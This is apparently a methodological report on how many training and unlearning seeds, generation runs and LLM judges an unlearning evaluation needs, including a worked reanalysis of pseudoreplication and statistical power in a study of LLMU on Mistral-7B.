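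The order of the training data can also matter a lot. Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B on the same four datasets in four different orders and then applied gradient ascent. Depending on the order, its accuracy on GSM8K maths problems rose by as much as 6 percentage points or fell by as much as 23. Moving a whole dataset is a bigger change than picking a new seed, so this does not measure seed variation. But people who download a finished model usually don't know its training order either.

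### When nobody can retrain the original model

*OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025), a shared framework for unlearning experiments, distinguishes benchmarks like TOFU, in which researchers first fine-tune a model on the material to be forgotten, from those like WMDP, in which they start directly from a released model. Researchers can afford to remake the original model with new seeds when that means fine-tuning a small model, but not when it means pre-training Mistral-7B-Instruct, for which outsiders also lack the data.

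For an experiment on a released model, I is therefore 1, and the training variance is unknown. Repeated unlearning runs are still enough if the question is only what unlearning does to that model.

Testing only one starting model limits any claim about the method in general. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) argue that findings true of the one released copy of BERT, an early language model that thousands of researchers had studied through that copy, may not hold for the procedure that produced it. Repeated LLMU runs on Mistral-7B-Instruct can likewise show that LLMU damages this model on average, but not that it would do equal damage to another model trained in the same way with a different seed, let alone to a Llama or Qwen model.

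Sellam and colleagues pre-trained BERT 25 times with different seeds and released all the copies. *PolyPythias* (2025) did the same for the Pythia family of language models, with ten seeds at each of five sizes. A researcher could apply an unlearning method to all ten models of one size and compare each result with the model it started from. Sellam and colleagues recommend this paired design for testing any intervention on a trained model because it accounts for differences that existed before the intervention. However, the PolyPythias models are far smaller than Mistral-7B and aren't trained to follow instructions, so a judge would grade them poorly even before unlearning.

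A paper on unlearning could also state the limit plainly, in almost the same words as *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (2026), which is not about unlearning. That paper repeats the last stage of its training with three seeds from one shared starting point, and says that the resulting statistics depend on that starting point and "do not quantify full-pipeline seed variation".

### How many seeds recent papers use

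Recent papers on unlearning range from one seed to about five. The following are examples and not a representative sample.

*BLADE* (Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee, 2026) reports means and standard deviations over five random seeds for most of its experiments, on three benchmarks. *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) averages all its results over three random seeds and cites this in response to a checklist question about error bars. An average over seeds varies less than a single run, but it does not show how much the runs differed.

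*Spectral Unlearning* (2026) averages all its results over three random seeds and cites this in answer to a checklist question about error bars. An average is steadier than a single run, but it does not show how much the runs differed.

*Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) repeats one of its comparisons with three training seeds. The new method improved the overall unlearning score by 0.100, with a standard deviation of 0.003. It improved a second measure, how quickly a model recovers the forgotten answers after retraining on a few of them, by almost the same amount, 0.101, but the standard deviation was 0.032, about ten times as large. A small spread on one measure therefore does not guarantee a small spread on another, such as a judge score on harmless questions.

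Other papers use a single run. *Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures* (2026) reports one run on TOFU and gives seed variation only for a different dataset. Its TOFU run starts from the model that other researchers use, so that the numbers are comparable. Sharing an original model makes methods easier to compare, but it also means that every paper's results depend on the same training seed, so agreement between papers does not show that a finding would hold with a different one.

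*Graph-Guided Selective Unlearning for Language Models* (2026) also uses one training seed and lists this as a limitation. It resamples its test questions to calculate confidence intervals, but does not present these as variation between seeds.

Dorna and colleagues compared eight methods on TOFU and ranked SimNPO, a simplified version of NPO, first with an overall score of 0.53, ahead of RMU with 0.52. They tried 27 settings for each method, but the published comparison has no error bars. If scores vary between seeds by even 0.01, another seed could reverse the order of these two methods.

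## How much sampled answers and the judge add to the variation

An unlearned model's average judge score can change even if its weights stay the same. The model samples its words at random, so it may write a different answer to the same prompt. The judge is also a language model, and may give the same answer a different grade the second time. Switching to another judge will usually change the grades too.

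Ko and colleagues had each unlearned model generate three sets of answers. Their paper doesn't describe grading the same answers more than once, so the differences between the sets' scores combine variation in the answers with inconsistency in the judge. Other experiments have measured the two separately.

### Grading the same answer again

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, tested two of the judges in the running example, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini. Each judge graded two answers to each of 29 questions, 50 times per answer, on a scale from 1 to 10. The temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, stayed at its default of 1.

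The intraclass correlation, here the share of variance between answers, was about 0.58 for GPT-4o mini and 0.77 for GPT-4.1 mini. The remaining variance, about 42% and 23% respectively, was noise between repeat gradings.

These reliabilities are low partly because the answers were similar. Yagubyan deliberately chose good answers, with average grades of about 9.3 and 9.4, so the judges had few real differences to detect. The size of the noise is more useful here than the reliabilities, and repeat grades of the same answer had a standard deviation of about 0.60 points. If the answers themselves had differed by a standard deviation of 2.5 points, as they easily might after a damaging unlearning run, the same noise would have given an intraclass correlation of about 0.95.

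Averaging over 161 prompts with one grade each reduces noise of 0.60 points to 0.60 / √161, or about 0.05. This figure is only a rough guide to the running example, because a judge may be less consistent on half-garbled answers than on good ones.

Other judges are inconsistent too. The 2025 paper *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* took ten gradings per answer from 12 judges at a temperature of 0.7. Even the most stable judges reached only 70–80% agreement with themselves.

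A model often gives different grades to the same answer even at a temperature of zero, where it should always choose the most likely next word. When Yagubyan asked the judges which of two answers was better, lowering the temperature to zero cut the share of verdicts that differed from the judge's own majority from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1 mini.

In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) ran four judges, one from Google's Gemini family and three from Anthropic's Claude family, ten times each on the same answers at temperature zero. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its verdict between two runs in 0.13% of comparisons on one benchmark, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 9.7% on another. Ayyagari did not establish the cause but suspects the way cloud servers group requests, which can change how numbers are rounded. Most of this noise averaged out over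 hundreds of prompts, and no model's overall win or loss against the benchmark's reference model changed between runs.

Anyone repeating such a measurement should check that the judge actually graded the answers again. Anand (2026) found in *Ask Which, Not How Good* that an intermediate server had at first returned stored copies of earlier responses for 99.8% of the repeat gradings, so the judges looked perfectly consistent.

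### Sampling a new answer

*CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) separated the variation caused by sampling new answers from other sources of variation. Five models each answered the 80 MT-Bench questions ten times, and the same five models graded all the answers.

The variance from sampling new answers was 0.27 for Qwen 2.5 7B, the smallest model, and 0.24 for Llama 3.3 70B. It was 0.08 for GPT-5.2 and practically zero for Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Stronger models may word an answer differently each time, but its quality hardly changes.

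Qwen is closest in size to the Mistral model that Ko and colleagues used, so its figures give a rough idea of what to expect for Mistral. New answers alone would give the average over 161 prompts a standard deviation of √(0.266 / 161), or about 0.04. Adding Qwen's entire residual variance of 1.486, which includes re-grading noise and the judges' reactions to particular questions, raises the estimate to about 0.10. Neither estimate appears in the paper. The original Mistral model's averages had similar standard deviations, from 0.03 to 0.12.

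An unlearned model could vary more than the original, which gives a reasonable answer nearly every time. A damaged model may answer a question well in one run and write gibberish in the next.

### Changing the judge

Different judges usually disagree more than one judge disagrees with itself. *MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, measured both kinds of disagreement on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-4o mini graded 200 answers per task ten times, at temperature zero and with a fixed seed. In a second experiment, three judges from different companies each graded 200 answers for every quality the benchmark measures.

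Repeat grades from GPT-4o mini had an average standard deviation of 0.043 to 0.054, depending on the quality being graded. The standard deviation between the three judges was 0.100 to 0.221, two to four times as large. These figures are standard deviations, although the paper calls this a comparison of variances. The variances differ by a factor of about 5 to 17.

Some of this disagreement arose because some judges were more lenient than others. For faithfulness to a source text, Mistral-Large-3 gave an average score of 0.898 and GPT-4o mini gave 0.823. But the judges also ranked the answers differently, so correcting each judge's scores by a constant would not have made their scores agree. GPT-4o mini marked an answer as unfaithful unless the source explicitly stated the causal link, whereas Llama 3.3 70B accepted reasonable inferences.

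Ayyagari's four judges scored the same MT-Bench answers, and their averages ranged from 7.64 to 9.58. That 1.9-point gap is almost as large as the 2.1-point drop that Ko and colleagues found after unlearning. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave an average of 8.33, while its successor, Claude Sonnet 4.6, gave 7.64.

### What more prompts can average out

Zhu and colleagues combine these sources in one formula. Suppose a model answers n questions m times each, and K judges, drawn at random from a panel of P, grade every answer. Then:

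variance of the average = question variance / n + answer variance / (n × m) + residual variance / (n × m × K) + (judge variance / K) × (P − K) / (P − 1)

The first three terms shrink as the number of questions, n, grows. The last term doesn't contain n, because a lenient judge is lenient on every question. It disappears only when the whole panel grades the answers, since the formula measures each judge's leniency against the panel's average.

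The table below applies the formula to the published estimates for Qwen, with one answer per question. The calculation is not in the paper.

| Source | Variance of a single grade | 80 questions, one judge | 800 questions, one judge | 80 questions, all five judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | 1.530 | 0.019 | 0.002 | 0.019 |
| New answer | 0.266 | 0.003 | 0.000 | 0.003 |
| Residual | 1.486 | 0.019 | 0.002 | 0.004 |
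| Judge | 0.947 | 0.947 | 0.947 | 0 |
| Standard deviation of the average | | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.16 |

Adding four judges removes most of the uncertainty here, while using ten times as many questions makes almost no difference. The question variance matters only if each evaluation draws new questions. Ko and colleagues used the same 161 prompts every time, so a hard prompt was equally hard in every run.

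Having five judges grade every answer takes five times as many judge calls as using one. Zhu and colleagues propose rotating the judges instead. The first judge grades the first answer, the second grades the second, and the cycle starts again after the fifth. Every judge grades the same number of answers, so their differences in leniency cancel in the average, and the rotation takes no more calls than a single judge would.

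They tested this with five judge calls per question, using the full panel's ranking of the five models as the reference. A single judge put the wrong model first in 51% of repetitions. The error rate fell to 33% when a judge was picked at random for each answer, 27% when all five judges graded one answer, and 20% with rotation.

Rotation cannot remove a bias that the whole panel shares. If all five judges are too harsh on short answers, so is their average.

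### When a judge's bias cancels

Someone measuring damage needs the difference between two scores, so a judge's leniency may not matter. Suppose a judge adds a bias b₁ to the original model's average and b₂ to the unlearned model's. The measured drop is then:

measured drop = true drop + b₁ − b₂

If the two biases are equal, they cancel. This seems to have happened in the running example. The averages from the three judges differed by up to 0.62 points on the adjacent set before unlearning and by up to 0.54 afterwards, but the three drops differed by only 0.08.

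The biases can cancel only if the judge and its instructions stay the same. In Ayyagari's experiment, scores from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 differed by 0.69 points, which would have hidden a moderate loss if a laboratory had graded the original model with the first and the unlearned model with the second. The wording of the instructions also affects some judges more than others. In *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026), the prompting strategy accounted for 1.2% of the variance in scores on its own, and its interaction with the choice of judge accounted for another 5.6%.

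Even with the same judge and instructions, the bias may depend on the kind of answer. Two judges could give the same scores to all normal answers, but one could give garbled text a 1 while the other gives it a 3 for containing a few relevant words. If a quarter of the unlearned model's answers are garbled, the drops measured with the two judges will differ by half a point. Adding more prompts will not remove this gap.

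Anand calls this kind of error a system-by-judge interaction, where a system is a model with a particular prompt setup. In an experiment with 42 systems and nine judges, Anand estimated how large a gap between two systems' scores must be to stand out from this error if a single judge graded infinitely many questions. The gap was 0.40 to 1.09 points on a scale from 0 to 5, depending on the set of questions, which is equivalent to about 0.7 to 2.0 points on a scale from 1 to 10. The panel included a deliberately weak judge and an outdated one, which inflates these figures. The experiment did not involve unlearning.

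The three drops agree closely, which suggests a much smaller interaction in the running example. However, all three judges are OpenAI models and may react to garbled text in the same way. In a separate test with open models, Anand found that judges from different model families disagreed more than twice as much as judges from the same family.

Papers on unlearning that compare judges have found mixed results:

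- *REDaCT* (2026) compared Claude Sonnet 4.6 with GPT-4o on 100 answers from unlearned models to forget-set questions. The judges chose the same one of four labels for 94% of the final answers.
- In *GRACE* (2026), three judges agreed strongly on five of six qualities. On the sixth, their agreement was only 0.45 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce.
- *Towards Benign Memory Forgetting for Selective Multimodal Large Language Model Unlearning* (2025) had two judges grade the same unlearned model. Their scores for factual content differed by at most 0.1, but one judge's scores for meaningfulness were 0.45 to 0.84 points higher.
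- *ASRU* (2026) compared GPT-4o mini with three people. The judge's average was higher than theirs for how well refusals fitted the context (2.98 against 2.33) and lower for forgetting (3.04 against 4.37). Changing the judge altered the scores but not the ranking of the unlearning methods.

Most of these comparisons concern forgetting, so they are only indirect evidence about damage. But they show that a judge can be lenient about one quality of an answer and strict about another, and unlearning may change those qualities by different amounts.

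Researchers could also show the judge both answers and ask which is better. When Anand tried this, the system-by-judge interaction almost vanished. But a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first, so each pair needs grading in both orders. This method also produces a win rate, which measures how often the unlearned model does worse but not by how many points.

### A ceiling for the noise between generation runs

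None of these studies measured how much a badly damaged model's score varies between generation runs. But grades can only range from 1 to 10, which limits the variation.

The standard deviation of a prompt's grades is at most 4.5. Grades run from 1 to 10, so none is more than 4.5 points from 5.5, and their average squared distance from 5.5 is at most 4.5². The variance is the average squared distance from the mean, which is never larger than the average squared distance from any other point, so it is also at most 4.5². A prompt would reach this limit if the model's answer received a 1 half of the time and a 10 the other half.

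Now suppose that the noise on each prompt is independent of the noise on the others. The average over 161 prompts then has a standard deviation of at most:

4.5 / √161 = 0.355

Rounded up, the ceiling on the standard deviation of the average is 0.36. It covers variation from both new answers and re-grading, because each run gives one grade per prompt and the ceiling holds whatever makes that grade change between runs. The true figure is probably well below the ceiling. If every prompt had a one-in-four chance of a 1 and otherwise received a 7, the standard deviation would be about 0.20.

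With GPT-4o mini as judge, the nine averages after unlearning had a standard deviation of 2.05, almost six times the ceiling of 0.355. Noise between generation runs should therefore explain at most about 3% of the variance (0.355² / 2.05² ≈ 0.03). If the assumption of independence holds, the rest must come from differences between the three unlearned models. The paper by Ko and colleagues does not include this calculation.

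Independence is a reasonable assumption for ordinary sampling, because the model answers each prompt separately. The assumption fails if something shifts all the grades in a run together. For example, the judge's provider might update it between two runs, or someone might accidentally set a different temperature or a shorter answer length limit.

Even a weak connection between prompts raises the ceiling considerably. If the noise on any two prompts has a correlation of r, the ceiling becomes:

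4.5 × √[(1 + 160r) / 161]

With r = 0.1, this is already 1.46 points.

A shared shift is unlikely to explain the spread in the running example, though. The original model's averages hardly varied, so any fault that affected both models equally must have been small. A change in one judge would not have affected the other two, yet the spread after unlearning was about two points under all three judges. Only a fault in producing the unlearned models' answers could have shifted all three judges' grades without changing the original model's scores.

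## Which runs count as independent

The nine run averages behind the published p-values come from only three unlearned models, with three sets of answers from each. Sets from the same model get nearly the same score, so the second and third add little information. A t-test on all nine averages treats each one as if it came from a separate run of LLMU.

Ko and colleagues do not publish the nine individual averages. If the three models scored 6.6, 6.6 and 2.5, and each got the same score all three times, the nine averages would have almost exactly the published mean and standard deviation. Collecting a hundred sets of answers per model would give 300 numbers, but they would still come from only three unlearning runs.

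### Pseudoreplication

Hurlbert (1984), in *Pseudoreplication and the Design of Ecological Field Experiments*, called this kind of mistake pseudoreplication. It means testing for a treatment's effect without repeating the treatment itself, or with repeats that are not independent.

In one of Hurlbert's examples, a researcher tests whether maple leaves in a lake rot at different rates at depths of 1 metre and 10 metres. The researcher puts eight bags of leaves at a single spot at each depth, and after a month a t-test on the 16 bags gives a significant result. This is good evidence that leaves rot at different rates at those two spots, but it is not evidence about depth, because two spots at the same depth might have differed just as much. In the unlearning experiment, an unlearned model corresponds to a spot in the lake, and a set of answers corresponds to a bag of leaves.

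Taking more measurements of the same units makes false positives more likely. Hurlbert imagines a researcher who sprays a harmless herbicide on one half of a field and then counts beetles in both halves, which already differed slightly. With three samples from each half and a cut-off of 0.05, a t-test wrongly shows an effect of the herbicide 6% of the time. With 30 samples the rate is 16%, and with enough samples it approaches 100%, because of the original difference between the halves. If the researcher instead sprays small plots chosen at random across the field, and counts each plot once, the rate stays at 5% however many plots there are.

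The experiment by Ko and colleagues is better than the lake experiment because they repeated the unlearning. It fits the kind of error Hurlbert called sacrificial pseudoreplication, in which real replicates exist but the analyst counts several measurements from each as independent, and so sacrifices the information about how much the replicates differ. The recent examples Hurlbert cites all had just two replicates per treatment, and valid tests would have produced fewer significant differences, or none.

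Treating repeated measurements as independent can make a p-value far too small. *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies* (Lazic, 2010) simulated ten measurements on each of two rats from a population with a true mean of 50. A test of whether the mean differed from 50 gave a p-value of 0.00000027 when it treated all 20 measurements as independent, and 0.287 when it used only the two rats' averages.

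The mistake is common in laboratory and field research. Hurlbert found it in 48% of the ecological field experiments he reviewed that used statistical tests. *What exactly is 'N' in cell culture and animal experiments?* reports it in 46% of studies in which researchers treated pregnant animals and measured the effects in their offspring. Only 22% of those studies had genuine replication. The other 32% gave too little information to tell, but according to the paper, most of them probably had the problem too.

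Krishnamachari (2026) gives a computing example in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*. A student simulates a million data packets in one run of a network and reports a sample size of one million, but has only one experimental unit, observed a million times. Krishnamachari advises summarising each independent run by one number and then testing those numbers. Hurlbert and Lazic recommend the same remedy, which requires only an ordinary t-test.

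### How much the extra generation runs are worth

The variance formula for nested experiments comes from Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *On the Importance of Multiple Training Seeds for Evaluating Machine Unlearning*, who ran the experiment with 75 training seeds. They assume that an unlearned model always gets the same score. That is reasonable for an image classifier's accuracy on a fixed set of pictures, but a language model that samples its answers gets a slightly different score each time. With G generation runs for each unlearned model, the formula needs a third term:

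variance of the average = (training variance + unlearning variance / J + generation variance / (J × G)) / I

As before, I is the number of training seeds and J is the number of unlearning seeds per training seed. The generation variance measures how much a fixed model's average score changes between generation runs, including any inconsistency in the judge.

G appears only in the last term, so more generation runs cannot reduce the first two terms. For a claim about LLMU on the one original model that Ko and colleagues used, the training term drops out, and the variance is unlearning variance / 3 + generation variance / 9.

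If generation noise is at its ceiling of 0.36, the generation variance is 0.13. For the adjacent set, with GPT-4o mini as judge, the published spread of 2.05 then implies an unlearning variance of roughly 5.4. The table below shows the standard errors that different designs would have. The paper by Ko and colleagues does not include these figures or the other recalculations in this section, which are all based on its rounded results.

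| Unlearning seeds | Generation runs per seed | Sets of answers | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 1.36 |
| 3 | 3 | 9 | 1.35 |
| 3 | 100 | 300 | 1.35 |
| 9 | 1 | 9 | 0.79 |

Two extra generation runs per model reduced the standard error by about 0.01. Nine unlearning seeds with one generation run each would have nearly halved the standard error with the same number of answers, but would have required six more unlearning runs.

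Medical and educational researchers often express this loss as an effective sample size, the number of independent observations that would give an equally precise average. They meet the problem when they study patients within medical practices or students within classes. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* gives the usual correction, the design effect, for groups of m observations with an intraclass correlation of ρ:

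design effect = 1 + ρ × (m − 1)

effective sample size = number of observations / design effect

If ρ is 0, the design effect is 1 and every observation counts in full. If ρ is 1, the effective sample size equals the number of groups. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* points out that measuring more than one member of each group then has no advantage.

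The nine runs are in groups of three, and each group contains answers from one unlearned model. The intraclass correlation is about 0.98 even with generation noise at its ceiling, so the nine runs count as 9 / 2.96, or about 3.0 independent runs. Most intraclass correlations in practice are between 0 and 0.20, according to the educational guide. At 0.20, the nine runs would count as 9 / 1.4, or about 6.4.

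The effective sample size describes how precise the average is, but it cannot be used in place of the degrees of freedom. Even with an intraclass correlation of 0.20, an analyst would have only three models from which to estimate how much models differ. Hurlbert makes this point about fields and ponds, where extra samples from each unit make that unit's average more precise but add no degrees of freedom for testing the treatment.

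### The adjacent set with three seeds

To repeat the t-test with the unlearning seed as the independent unit, one needs the standard deviation of the three models' averages. Ko and colleagues publish only the standard deviation of all nine run averages, but one assumption is enough to convert it. Suppose that generation noise is negligible, so that each model's three run averages are identical. For GPT-4o mini, the calculation is:

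1. The squared distances of the nine averages from their mean add up to 8 × 2.05² = 33.62.
2. Each model contributes the same squared distance three times, so the squared distances of the three models add up to 33.62 / 3 = 11.21.
3. Dividing by 2, one less than the number of models, gives a variance of 5.60 and a standard deviation of 2.37.
4. The standard error is 2.37 / √3 = 1.37.
5. The drop of 2.09 points is 1.53 standard errors, so t = 1.53.
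6. With 2 degrees of freedom, the p-value is 0.27.

The published p-value was 0.016. With three seeds, the drop is no longer significant.

The 95% confidence interval also becomes much wider, going from a loss of 0.5 to 3.7 points with nine runs to a range between a gain of 3.8 and a loss of 8.0 with three seeds. The original model scored 7.33 on a scale from 1 to 10, so the average can rise by at most 2.67 points and fall by at most 6.33. The three-seed interval therefore includes every effect that LLMU could have on the average.

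Counting nine runs as independent halves the standard error, from 1.37 to 0.68, and raises the degrees of freedom from 2 to about 8, which lowers the multiplier for a 95% interval from 4.30 to 2.30. Correcting only the standard error would give a p-value of about 0.16, and correcting only the degrees of freedom would give about 0.09, so either correction alone would make the result non-significant at the 0.05 level.

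The same arithmetic gives the nine-run test's false-positive rate. If LLMU did not change the average, and each model's three run averages were identical, the test would still find a significant difference about 37% of the time, assuming the models' scores are normally distributed. Lazic reports the same rate for a different case, a comparison of two groups of ten observations with an intraclass correlation of 0.30.

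Real generation noise is not exactly zero, but assuming that it is hardly changes the result. With noise at its ceiling of 0.36, the p-value would be 0.26 instead of 0.27. The assumption is also cautious, because any noise would mean that part of the published spread came from the answers and not from the models, which would make the p-value slightly smaller.

### The latent set stays significant

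Three seeds can still produce a significant result after this correction, as the drop on the latent set shows. The questions in that set were chosen for such failures, so the drop is poor evidence of damage in general, but it is a useful check on the arithmetic.

| Prompts | Judge | Drop | Standard deviation between seeds | t | p, three seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjacent set | GPT-4o mini | 2.09 | 2.37 | 1.5 | 0.27 |
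| Adjacent set | GPT-4.1 mini | 2.16 | 2.46 | 1.5 | 0.27 |
| Adjacent set | o3-mini | 2.17 | 2.44 | 1.5 | 0.26 |
| Latent set | GPT-4o mini | 3.89 | 0.44 | 15.4 | 0.004 |
| Latent set | GPT-4.1 mini | 4.07 | 0.57 | 12.5 | 0.006 |
| Latent set | o3-mini | 3.99 | 0.52 | 13.3 | 0.006 |

The drop on the latent set is nearly twice as large as on the adjacent set, but the two sets differ mainly in how much the results vary between models. All three unlearned models did badly on the latent questions. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, the standard deviation between them was 0.44 points, and the 95% interval for the loss is 2.8 to 5.0 points. On the adjacent set, the models' results differed by more than the average drop.

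### The original model and the judges add no seeds

These calculations treat the original model's score as fixed, as in a one-sample t-test, because it varies only with the sampled answers and the judge's grades. With nine generation runs, the standard error of the model's average score on the adjacent set is 0.12 / √9, or 0.04. Including this error would raise the standard error of the drop by less than 0.001.

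More generation runs of the original model would make the 7.33 estimate slightly more precise, but they would not help predict the result of the next LLMU run.

The three judges do not add replications either, since they graded the same answers. Pooling their results would give 27 run averages. If an analyst counted these as independent drops, t would rise to about 5.3 and the p-value would fall far below 0.001. With enough judges, the analyst could make the p-value as small as desired without running LLMU again.

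Judges are not independent of each other. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured how often nine language models made the same mistakes on items with known correct labels. All nine were wrong on 51 items, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. The paper reports an average correlation of 0.39 between their errors, which makes the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent ones after correcting for the design effect.

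*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a lower correlation of 0.21 among ten open models, so together they were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. It warns against tests that count every vote as a separate observation, and compares them with a test that counts each pair of answers once, however many judges voted on it.

Even completely independent judges would not solve the problem in the running example. Averaging their scores would give a more precise score for each of the three unlearned models, but there would still be only three models.

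### Another experiment with nine runs

Microsoft's *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (Shaik, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) tests how well AI systems answer questions about Word, Excel and PowerPoint files. It uses the same three-by-three structure for its harder questions. Each system produced three sets of answers, and a panel of three judges graded each set three times, which gave nine runs per system.

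They calculated the confidence interval from the three sets of answers, not the nine runs, because gradings of the same answers are correlated. This gave 2 degrees of freedom and a multiplier of 4.303. For GPT-5.5 Thinking, the average accuracy was 59.35% and the standard deviation between sets of answers was 0.45 percentage points, so the interval was 4.303 × 0.45 / √3, or about 1.1 points on either side. Treating the nine runs as independent would have given only about 0.3 points, by the same kind of recalculation as above.

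Shaik and colleagues also separated the two sources of noise. The standard deviation across new answers was 1.6 to 3.1 times that across repeat gradings, so they conclude that collecting more answers is a better use of the budget than grading the same ones again.

Shaik and colleagues count each set of answers as an independent unit. This suits their question, which is how well three existing products perform, because each new set is a fresh sample of a product's performance. A test of what LLMU does on average requires a new run of LLMU for each independent unit, so a new set of answers is not enough.

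The unit can also be the test question. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) examines benchmarks on which language models attempt each programming problem several times. It recommends calculating intervals by resampling whole problems, with all their runs, and "never by pooling runs". Repeating the runs could narrow the intervals by at most 23%, because most of the uncertainty came from the choice of problems. Pooling runs overstated the uncertainty in some cases and understated it in others, by roughly a factor of two.

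### What the nine runs can show

The best argument for the nine-run test is that it describes the three unlearned models that Ko and colleagues produced. One can treat the three unlearning seeds as fixed and test whether these three models, taken together, score lower than the original. Lazic gives a parallel example of rats in four cages. If an analyst treats the cages as fixed, a significant difference is a finding about those four cages only. To learn about cages in general, the analyst has to treat the four as a random sample of cages.

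They clearly do. But for this question, the differences between the models are not noise, because nobody is trying to predict a fourth model. Only the answers and grades could have come out differently. With generation noise at its ceiling, the standard error is about 0.13, so the evidence is far stronger than a p-value of 0.016 suggests:

| What the drop describes | Standard error | 95% interval for the loss |
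|---|---|---|
| These three models | at most 0.13 | 1.8 to 2.3 |
| Nine runs counted as independent | 0.68 | 0.5 to 3.7 |
| LLMU on this original model | 1.37 | −3.8 to 8.0 |

The nine-run test therefore overstates the uncertainty about these three models and understates the uncertainty about the method. It would suit an experiment with nine unlearning seeds, but Ko and colleagues did not run one.

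Some researchers defend tests within a few units. Lazic criticised a study of neurons in two monkeys, and its lead author, Christopher Fiorillo, replied in the same article. He argued that the field cares about differences between neurons, and that it has made progress with two animals per study because brains vary relatively little in most of the phenomena it examines. The defence is reasonable when the units are known to be similar. It would apply fairly well to LLMU on the latent set, but the three models differ far too much on the adjacent set.

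*Phantom Gains* (2026) illustrates how misleading one seed can be when results vary between seeds. It tested language models trained on their own answers, using three seeds. With one method, which trains on the answer that most samples agree on, accuracy rose by 4.0 percentage points for the first seed but fell by 2.8 and 1.0 points for the others. It reports this spread instead of a pooled p-value, on the grounds that treating three seeds as a fixed effect is "not defensible".

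Fiorillo also described a stricter standard in the field, showing a significant effect in each monkey separately. Ko and colleagues could do the same by comparing each unlearned model with the original. Their published averages cannot replace that comparison, because the individual scores could be 6.6, 6.6 and 2.5, in which case all three models got worse, or 7.33, 5.72 and 2.67, in which case one did not.

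## What three seeds can and cannot show

Counting each unlearned model once raises the p-value for the adjacent set to 0.27. This could mean that LLMU does little damage on average, or that three seeds are too few to detect even severe damage. Finding out which requires calculating the smallest drop that three seeds could have detected.

### The smallest drop that three seeds can detect

Extra seeds shrink the standard error and lower the critical value that t must exceed. Going from three seeds to nine divides the standard error by 1.7 and lowers the critical value from 4.303 to 2.306.

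The table below assumes a standard deviation between seeds of 2.37 points, the value recalculated for GPT-4o mini on the adjacent set. Ko and colleagues did not publish a power calculation, so all the power figures for LLMU in this section were calculated for this report from their rounded results. These calculations treat the original model's score as fixed and the unlearned models' scores as normally distributed.

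| Seeds | Degrees of freedom | Critical t | Smallest significant drop | True drop detected with 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 4.303 | 5.9 points | 7.7 points (3.26 SD) |
| 5 | 4 | 2.776 | 2.9 points | 4.0 points (1.68 SD) |
| 9 | 8 | 2.306 | 1.8 points | 2.5 points (1.07 SD) |
| 10 | 9 | 2.262 | 1.7 points | 2.4 points (1.00 SD) |
| 13 | 12 | 2.179 | 1.4 points | 2.0 points (0.85 SD) |

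The values in the last column are higher than those in the column before it because a true drop exactly at the threshold would reach significance only about half the time.

The original model's score can fall by at most 6.33 points. With three seeds and this much spread, the test reaches 80% power only for drops of at least 7.7 points, so it could not reliably detect even the largest possible drop.

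For three seeds, the power of the two-sided test has a simple formula, in which d is the true drop divided by the standard deviation between seeds:

power = 1 − 0.95 × exp(−3d² / 20.5)

If the true drop were 2.09 points, d would be 0.88 and the power would be 15%. The formula agrees with simulations in *Using the Student's t-test with extremely small sample sizes* (de Winter, 2013). In 100,000 simulated experiments with three observations each, the test detected a difference of three standard deviations 74.7% of the time, and the formula gives 74.5%.

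On the latent set, the standard deviation was only 0.44 points, so three seeds would detect a drop of 1.4 points with 80% power. Three seeds can therefore be plenty for one set of questions but far too few for another with a larger standard deviation.

### How many seeds would have been enough

Detecting a true drop of 2.09 points with 80% power takes 13 seeds. Twelve fall just short, at 79%.

A common shortcut gives a lower number:

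seeds = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation / drop)²

This comes to 10.1, which rounds up to 11 seeds. The shortcut underestimates the number needed because it treats the standard deviation as known. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) compares the shortcut with a more exact method for an effect of similar size, a gain of 10 points with a standard deviation of 11.92. The shortcut gives 12 independent repetitions and the more exact method gives 14.

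Under the shortcut, detecting a drop half as large takes four times as many seeds. Comparing two methods doubles the shortcut's number for each method, because the results of both vary between seeds. If accuracy varies between seeds by 5 percentage points under both methods, detecting gains of 5, 3 and 2 points would take about 16, 44 and 99 seeds per method. Telling LLMU apart from another method with the same spread and a score 2.09 points higher would take about 22 seeds of each.

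All such plans depend on the standard deviation, which three seeds estimate very imprecisely. The estimate is 2.37, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.2 to 14.9, although a standard deviation on a scale from 1 to 10 cannot exceed 4.5. The experiment would need five seeds if the true value were 1.2 and about 39 if it were 4.5.

Small samples also underestimate the standard deviation on average, so plans based on them tend to include too few runs. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, give an example where each group needs 17 runs, but an unlucky five-run pilot could make seven look sufficient. They recommend at least 20 runs in the pilot, more than the 13 that the LLMU experiment itself would need.

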